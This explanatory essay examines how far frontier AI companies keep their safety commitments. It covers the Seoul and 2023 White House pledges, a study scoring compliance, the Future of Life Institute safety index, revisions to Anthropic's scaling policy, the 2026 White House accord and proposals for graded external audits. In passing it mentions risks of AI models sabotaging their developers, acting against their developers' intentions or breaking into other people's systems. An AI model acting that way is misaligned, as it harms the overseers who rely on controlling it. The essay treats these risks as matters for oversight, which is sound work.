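# Holding AI companies to their safety commitments: oversight bodies, disclosure and peer review

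## What makes a safety pledge binding

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, the companies that build them have promised governments and the public that they will test these models, guard them against theft, report on them and withhold them if they prove too dangerous. These promises are called safety commitments, or pledges. Most are voluntary, and the few laws that exist are recent. A pledge binds a company to the extent that other people would notice a breach and the company would face consequences for it.

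### What the companies promise

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contain the main promises in one place. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report publicly on what it can and cannot do. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

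The signatories agreed to put the details in a safety framework, a published document listing the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards on deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development, which is probably the most expensive of these measures.

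Companies report the results in two other kinds of document. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is the company's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its models in public release at the time, whereas a system card covers a single launch.

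### Why outsiders cannot easily tell

Because the company holds nearly all the information, outsiders usually have only its own account of whether it tested a model properly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such accounts rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a full description of how a model might help with a chemical weapon would be dangerous. The pledge to halt is especially hard to check, because if a company never halts, outsiders can't tell whether its models stayed below the threshold or one crossed it and the company carried on.

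Companies also write the standards they pledge to meet, and they can revise them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, describes the voluntary pledges as self-referential: the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results. Anthropic's framework went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In its log of those changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Its reason for the extension was that rushing makes tests worse, and it judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. The reason may well be a good one, but Anthropic was free to extend a deadline it had missed, and the public knows of the lapse only because the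 company reported it.

Keeping a safety pledge also puts a company at a disadvantage, because tests take staff and time and a delayed release hands customers to competitors. Anthropic's earlier framework included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the company dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's reason, which was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The fuller argument in Anthropic's policy is that if one developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. A critic can accept this and still object that the company dropped the commitment when keeping it looked expensive, which is the situation a commitment is for. The two sides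 disagree about whether one company's restraint does any good without the others, and a single company's promise cannot settle that.

Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones spend less and make similar claims. Buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful developers more.

### Moral, contractual and statutory promises

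Pledges also differ in who can enforce them. Nobody can sue a company for breaking a moral promise to the public, but the company risks its reputation. The Seoul commitments are moral promises, and so is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and says the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". It will publicly grade its own progress toward those goals.

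When a company makes a safety promise in a contract, the other party can sue if the company breaks it. Customers, including governments that buy software, can ask for such terms. Outside testers also have contracts, but these often protect the company more than the public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The public cannot enforce these contracts because it is not a party to them.

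A statutory promise is one that a law requires a company to make or keep. Under California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company still chooses most of the wording, but it must now follow what it writes, which gives it a reason to commit to less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem by calling for "measurable" risk tiers.

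These categories can overlap. A public statement made as a moral promise may have legal consequences if it was false and investors or customers relied on it.

### Five questions

Legal force is only part of what makes a pledge binding. A statute can require a company to keep a promise so vague that nothing it does would break it, and a company can break a precise promise because nobody is able to check. Five questions help distinguish one arrangement from another.

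1. Is the promise specific enough that outsiders could see the company break it? This takes a named risk, a date and a result that counts as failure.
2. Who checks, and who chooses and pays the checker? An examiner who needs the company's business next year has a reason to be gentle this year.
3. What may the checker see? The possibilities run from the public product, through the company's written report, to raw test records, unreleased models and interviews with staff.
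4. Who learns the result? It may go to the chief executive, the board, a regulator, investors or everyone.
5. What happens if the company fails? The answer is the sanction: the cost that the company bears for breaking its promise, such as a fine, a blocked release or liability in court.

Much of this follows a scheme that Goodman (2024) drew up for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. Goodman treats accountability as a chain in which disclosure and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation supports consequences through liability, regulation or the market. The question about specificity arises because evaluators need something definite to evaluate. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of the pledges that companies made in 2023, also ends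 by calling for clearly defined commitments that the public can verify.

In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check whether a company's claims are true and whether it has kept its promises. Under this definition, a university group's test of a public chatbot is not an audit, however good it is, because the group sees only what any customer sees.

### Rewriting a vague promise

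A company that pledges to "test for serious risks" could keep its promise by running one test on one model and ignoring the result.

A pledge that refers only to "serious risks" can be improved by naming the risk. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. This is far clearer than "serious risks", though two honest people could still disagree about "significantly". A numerical threshold would settle that disagreement. With illustrative figures, the pledge might read: "Before we release a model, 100 science graduates will attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. If the group with the model completes over 20% more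 of the tasks, we will not release it."

A serious objection to very precise pledges is that the science of evaluating models is young, so a test that looks sensible in January may turn out by June to measure the wrong thing. The company must then keep a bad promise or rewrite it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies can partly avoid this problem by being exact about procedure (who writes which document, and by when) and looser about substance. Anthropic's policy includes a roughly annual third-party review that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Procedural promises are easier to check, but a company could keep them all and still release a dangerous model.

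The draft also does not specify who runs the trial. If the company does, the public must again take its word. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports include some usable wording. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the reviewer should not be a team whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewer with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require standard terms of engagement and disclosure of financial ties, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. The example can borrow from both by having an outside laboratory run the trial. The company's independent directors would choose the laboratory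 from a list that a government institute keeps, and the company would pay the whole fee in advance, whatever the result.

The laboratory should also receive the release version of the model, the same model without safeguards, and the records of the company's own tests. If it can test only the release version, with every safeguard switched on, it learns little about what a user could do after getting past the safeguards. Anthropic's reviewers receive the risk report with almost nothing blacked out, which lets them judge its reasoning, but they would need the underlying material to check its facts.

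The review's result then has to reach somebody. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, and they may publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic, except confidential information. The timing is weaker, because reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, so their comments can arrive after the decision is made. Anthropic writes that it will try to work toward finishing the review earlier. In the example, by contrast, the laboratory publishes before the release.

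That leaves failure. A company can promise to be sorry, or to investigate itself, but a sanction has to lie in someone else's hands. A legislature could supply one. A company acting alone could write one into its contracts, and the promise would then read:

> Before we release a model, an outside laboratory will run a trial in which 100 science graduates attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon, half with the model and half with only a search engine. Our independent directors will choose the laboratory from a list that a government institute keeps, and we will pay its full fee in advance. The laboratory must have no financial interest in us. It will receive the release version of the model, a version without safeguards, and the records of our own tests. It will publish its findings at least 14 days before the release, leaving out only details that would help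 someone build a weapon. If the group with the model completes over 20% more of the tasks than the other group, we will not release the model. If we break any of these terms, every business customer may cancel its contract and recover the past year's fees.

Every question now has an answer, though each answer is debatable. Twenty per cent may be the wrong figure, and customers who like the model may never ask for their money back. The promise also now covers only one serious risk instead of all of them, so the company would need similar promises for cyberattacks, the theft of model weights and models that act against their developers' intentions.

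### Oversight bodies, disclosure and peer review

Oversight bodies are groups with a standing task of checking on a company. Some are inside the company, such as a safety committee of the board. Others are outside it, such as government testing institutes, auditors, and self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that set and enforce rules for their members, usually under a government regulator. Oversight bodies mainly answer the questions of who checks and what the checker may see. A body that can block a release or impose a fine also answers the question of what happens on failure. Hiring a checker does not by itself answer the other questions. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies in the White House accord have agreed to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline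 for finishing.

Disclosure mainly concerns who learns the result. Safety frameworks and system cards are public. An incident report goes to an authority after a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. A prospectus is for investors. In the United States, a company files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, on a form called an S-1, before selling shares to the public. Disclosure rules can also make promises more specific, since a company that must publish its thresholds has to decide what they are. Where the law punishes false statements, a company can also be penalized for a false disclosure.

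Peer review, in the strict sense, is the assessment of a research paper by independent experts whom a journal or conference has chosen. This is an unusual way to decide who checks a company's claims, because the author does not pick the reviewers and normally does not pay them. Reviewers can also press for specificity by asking whether a test measures what the company claims it measures, and whether the description is full enough for someone else to repeat the test. External review is a looser arrangement in which the company itself invites outside experts to criticise its research or risk report, but they may see confidential material that no journal referee would receive. In March 2026, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

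## The 2023 White House pledges and how far companies kept them

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to the Biden White House, the first major pledges that leading AI companies had given a government. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance. A company that broke a pledge risked little beyond its reputation, which makes the pledges a good baseline for comparison with later arrangements.

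In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed how far the companies had kept their pledges. The table lists the eight commitments, the number of yes-or-no tests (indicators) the researchers derived from each, and the sixteen companies' average score.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
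| 1. Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders | 3 | 23% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
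| 6. Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges, and help workers and citizens understand it | 3 | 35% |

Five days after the announcement, Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, gave the companies some credit for reasonably detailed statements of intent but pointed out that the text had no timelines, no auditing and no consequences for failure. The July version was also narrow. It covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier of the day, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that matched GPT-4 had arguably promised nothing about that model. The September version instead set the threshold by each company's own most advanced model.

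### How public evidence became a score

The White House text did not define success for any commitment, so Wang and colleagues split it into 30 short excerpts, such as "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", and wrote criteria for each. They then searched what sixteen companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an excerpt if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise.

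Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges, which led two careful people to different scores even when they used the same documents.

OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The scoring method explains a little of that gap, because Forum membership alone earned two of the 30 points.

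Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, counting Palantir, which the researchers did not consider a frontier developer. The study reports an average of 17% with Palantir at zero and 23% (the figure in the table) with Palantir given full marks by default. No frontier developer scored more than two points out of three.

The 34% average for third-party reporting is harder to excuse than secrecy about how a company guards its model weights, for which it may have good reason. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, works only if outsiders know about it, yet eight companies scored zero. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme, but the researchers refused the point because the company had never specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

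### Anthropic's score on model weights

Anthropic's result on the third commitment shows how much can turn on a phrase. There were three points to earn.

The first point was for keeping weights in a secure environment. Anthropic scored 1 because it had described several measures to protect them, including two-party controls, under which no employee can act alone. The second was for a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic scored 1 again because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that an insider risk programme existed. The third was for limiting access to people whose jobs require it. Anthropic scored 0 because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Its total was two points out of three, or 67%.

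Anthropic could have scored 100% by adding one sentence to that policy, without changing its security. It would still have earned its second point if its insider programme had been minimal.

The study measures only what companies have documented in public, so a company that complied in secret scores zero. Since only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, a zero on any other doesn't prove a broken promise. Companies can also score one for published compliance that has little substance. Google got the point for reporting its model's limitations because a short section at the end of a technical report noted that there were some. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. The average score for marking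 AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no audio or images received full marks. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the pledges changed anything. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would also do that to sell the models. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part of it. This would help, particularly if the companies also described what they were doing before the commitment.

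### A deadline in Seoul

Unlike the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 set a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen signatories did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were still missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025.

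Nobody punished the six companies that had not published a document by the day of the Paris summit. Identifying them did not require designing 30 indicators, because anyone could check that day whether a document existed. However, a publication deadline does not ensure that the documents are good.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts to judge quality as well. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for the July 2026 edition. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Most of it was public, but the institute also used survey responses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for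 themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results on a scale of 0 to 4.3. The 2025 figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 |
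| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – |

Six of the seven companies in both editions scored higher in 2026, but the differences are small and mean little when graders set their own weights. Over much the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A company's average can evidently hold steady even when it gives up one of its most important promises, so it makes sense to read the reviewers' comments before the grades.

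Some scepticism about the panel is fair. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its worries. This probably affects the harshness of the grades more than the companies' ranking. It may matter most for "existential safety" (plans for keeping control of very powerful AI), where no company got more than a D+. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven graders agreed.

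Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their weights openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. The objection has some merit, since a company cannot monitor how people use a model once it has released the weights. Mistral could still publish a full safety framework, as it promised to do in Seoul and as the index now recommends.

It is unclear whether grades change what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he is not a neutral source. Somewhat better evidence comes from an older index that scores technology companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and concluded that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy and usable information.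 That information puts pressure on companies only if someone outside them uses it.

### Three promises that companies missed or rewrote

In each of these cases the company offered its own reading of what it had promised, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new team would lead the work, but by May 2024 both of its leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received close to 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August, he said OpenAI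 was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

That is a different promise, because "safety efforts across the entire company" could include filtering abusive chats, which a company with a popular product has to do anyway. The original wording was also unclear about whether the 20% would come in even yearly portions or mostly at the end. It did not require OpenAI to publish how it divided its computing power, so outsiders had to choose between believing the company and believing people who had left.

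Whether Google kept its commitments depends on what counts as a "release". The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, 22 days later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

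I think most readers would agree that the lawmakers had the stronger argument on substance, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people have the model. It is less clear that the text of the pledges supports them. Both sets of pledges called for public reporting, but neither set a deadline or specified whether a release labelled "experimental" counted.

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that pausing alone made little sense. At the same time, it added regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and outside review of some of the reports. The new promises commit the company to less, but they are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a report came out on time, while nobody could be sure that Anthropic would have paused. The graders' summary in the Future of Life Institute's index lists the commitment to third-party audits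 among Anthropic's strengths, but its first recommendation is to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments".

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three make their support conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. None of the companies has offered to stop first, or defined what would trigger a pause and who would decide.

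### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 several of the same companies sent representatives to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had gathered AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes confidential discussions over the autumn and lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls all of these companies except Amazon signatories, but the foundation's announcement mentions only participants and contributors.

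The principles include no way to check whether companies follow them. The Ditchley Foundation states that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that they carry no penalties and that no body monitors compliance. They are also vaguer than the 2023 pledges. A researcher could check one of those pledges by looking for a bug bounty, but it is hard to know what would breach the principle "Prudence at the frontier is common sense".

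Supporters can reply that journalists and campaigners can quote a public statement made in front of a king back at the company that made it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also sat on the index's panel, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

The text beneath the ten headings is more concrete in places. According to Thesis9, it says that anyone facing a high-stakes decision in a field such as health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a person if AI played a part. A patient who was refused such an appeal would know without an inspector that the principle had been broken. But because no body oversees the principles, the patient would have to complain to a court, a regulator or a newspaper.

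## The 2026 White House accord and auditors hired by the companies

The Dumfries House Principles do not put anyone in charge of checking that they are followed. By contrast, six American companies had signed an accord at the White House two months earlier, on 29 September 2026, in which each promised to bring in an independent auditor. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

### Four commitments and six signatures

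The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies, on the same day, to use in place of "artificial intelligence". It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump signed as well. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four "layers" that each company agreed to put in place:

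1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The areas to watch include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
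3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who separately assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks have a similar arrangement, in which the staff who take risks answer to a second group that monitors them and a third that audits both. A government supervisor can also fine a bank if the arrangement fails, but the accord has no such supervisor. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Asked about outside scrutiny, Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models, which is roughly what the third group would have to do. He said the Justice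 Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases against businesses for deceiving the public.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The 2023 pledges, for instance, included having outside testers attack the models. Having an auditor examine a company's controls is a larger step, because controls include what staff do as well as how a model responds.

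Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 pledges and Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text. No European or Chinese developer signed either. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it among the guests. Administration officials reportedly helped shape the wording, but the first draft of the rules came from a company that would be subject to them.

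The wording matters most in the third layer, where the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs a filter to catch half of all requests for help with a cyberattack, and the filter does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended.

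### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan lists the dates that came out of the meeting:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
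| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates improve on the September text. If the companies name their auditors, anyone will be able to check on New Year's Day whether all six have one, just as anyone could count safety frameworks on the day of the Paris summit. The promise about the board meeting is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

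Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have its own minimum standards for the auditor to apply. It may well ask the new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be checking its own work. If a company waits until the deadline to hire its auditor and its board committee meets on time, the committee will review compliance at most a few weeks later, when it is unlikely to have a serious audit to consider.

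No date has been set for the auditors to finish. Under the accord, their findings go to the board committee. The signatories did not promise to show them to the government, customers or the public, although they wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. There is also no rule about what must happen if the auditor finds a serious fault. The company should fix it, but could keep selling the model in the meantime.

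Some of the sharpest complaints about the accord have come from auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which assesses technology companies' security and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord.

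Another working auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that rules would protect auditors who do the job properly from being undercut by those who don't. A buyer who wants only a certificate has no reason to pay for a thorough audit. Careful AI developers face the same problem of being undercut by less careful competitors.

### What a full audit would involve

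Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for filling these gaps in January 2026, eight months before the accord. Under their proposal, an auditor checks whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and also judges its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The second task would allow the auditor to catch a filter that works as intended but is inadequate.

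The scope is wider than the accord's. It covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system, including ordinary errors that hurt a user
- the theft of models or of users' data
- social harms that emerge with use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

The accord names examples of the first two but mentions neither stolen models nor social harms.

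The auditor would also examine the company as a whole, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. For example, staff may already be using an unreleased model to write code, which a test of the public product would miss. The auditor would therefore need to interview staff and see the inside of the models, how the company trained them, how it divided its computing power, and minutes and other records of its decisions. Such records could have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI gave its safety team 20% of its computing power. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

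Auditors would choose their own tests instead of only confirming the company's. The company could correct factual mistakes in a draft but could not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary or a version with sensitive details removed. Because companies change their models and software constantly, each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would expire when those conditions no longer applied. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

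How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much it has to take on trust. The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The sample conclusions below are illustrations, based on a company that claims its safeguards prevent customers from getting help with a biological weapon.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company; mostly concerns one system | "The version we received refused nearly all our dangerous requests. We assume that customers get the same version." |
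| 2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word; looks at the whole company | "Records and interviews support the company's account of its safeguards, including for models that only staff use. We assume that the records are genuine." |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | "We checked most of the evidence ourselves, but a determined deception could have escaped us." |
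| 4 | Enough independent evidence to rule out significant deception | "The company is not hiding another model or giving us false records that would change our findings." |

Level 1 is the highest level anyone reaches today. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them so.

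Every audit in the next year or two will therefore depend on the company not lying to its auditor. Financial auditors are in much the same position, but American law forbids a listed company's directors and officers from misleading them. The accord has no comparable rule. It also doesn't specify a level of assurance, so an evaluator with no more access than a paying customer could arguably satisfy it.

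### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators in the company. A visiting auditor knows to ask for something only if someone has mentioned it, but an evaluator who works in the building can notice that a test was cut short or that a team is worried. An embedded evaluator could also raise a problem before a release. Comments from Anthropic's current outside reviewers can come too late for that.

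Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are assessing may come to like them and to see problems as they do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts this risk to have resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and limits it by moving inspectors to another site after seven years at most. It also employs the inspectors itself, so a plant that dislikes its inspector cannot end the arrangement. A private evaluator at an AI company stays only as long as the company allows, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. Embedding can give evaluators much better information, but they still need protected jobs and someone outside the company to report to.

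### Who picks and pays the auditor

The main objection to the accord is that a company that picks and pays its own auditor will get the report it wants. Even an honest auditor can favor a client in many small ways, such as testing when conditions suit the company or accepting an explanation it should have questioned.

A large randomised experiment has tested this objection with factories instead of AI companies. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a certified private auditor each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator, which could order the plant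 to close.

The researchers took 473 plants and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system, leaving the others with the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so the plant had no choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward or punish them.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the same measurements. These visits are known as back-checks.
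- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract no attention.

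Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The new incentives therefore changed how the same people behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants differ from one another). The drop was modest, but the largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate figures. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

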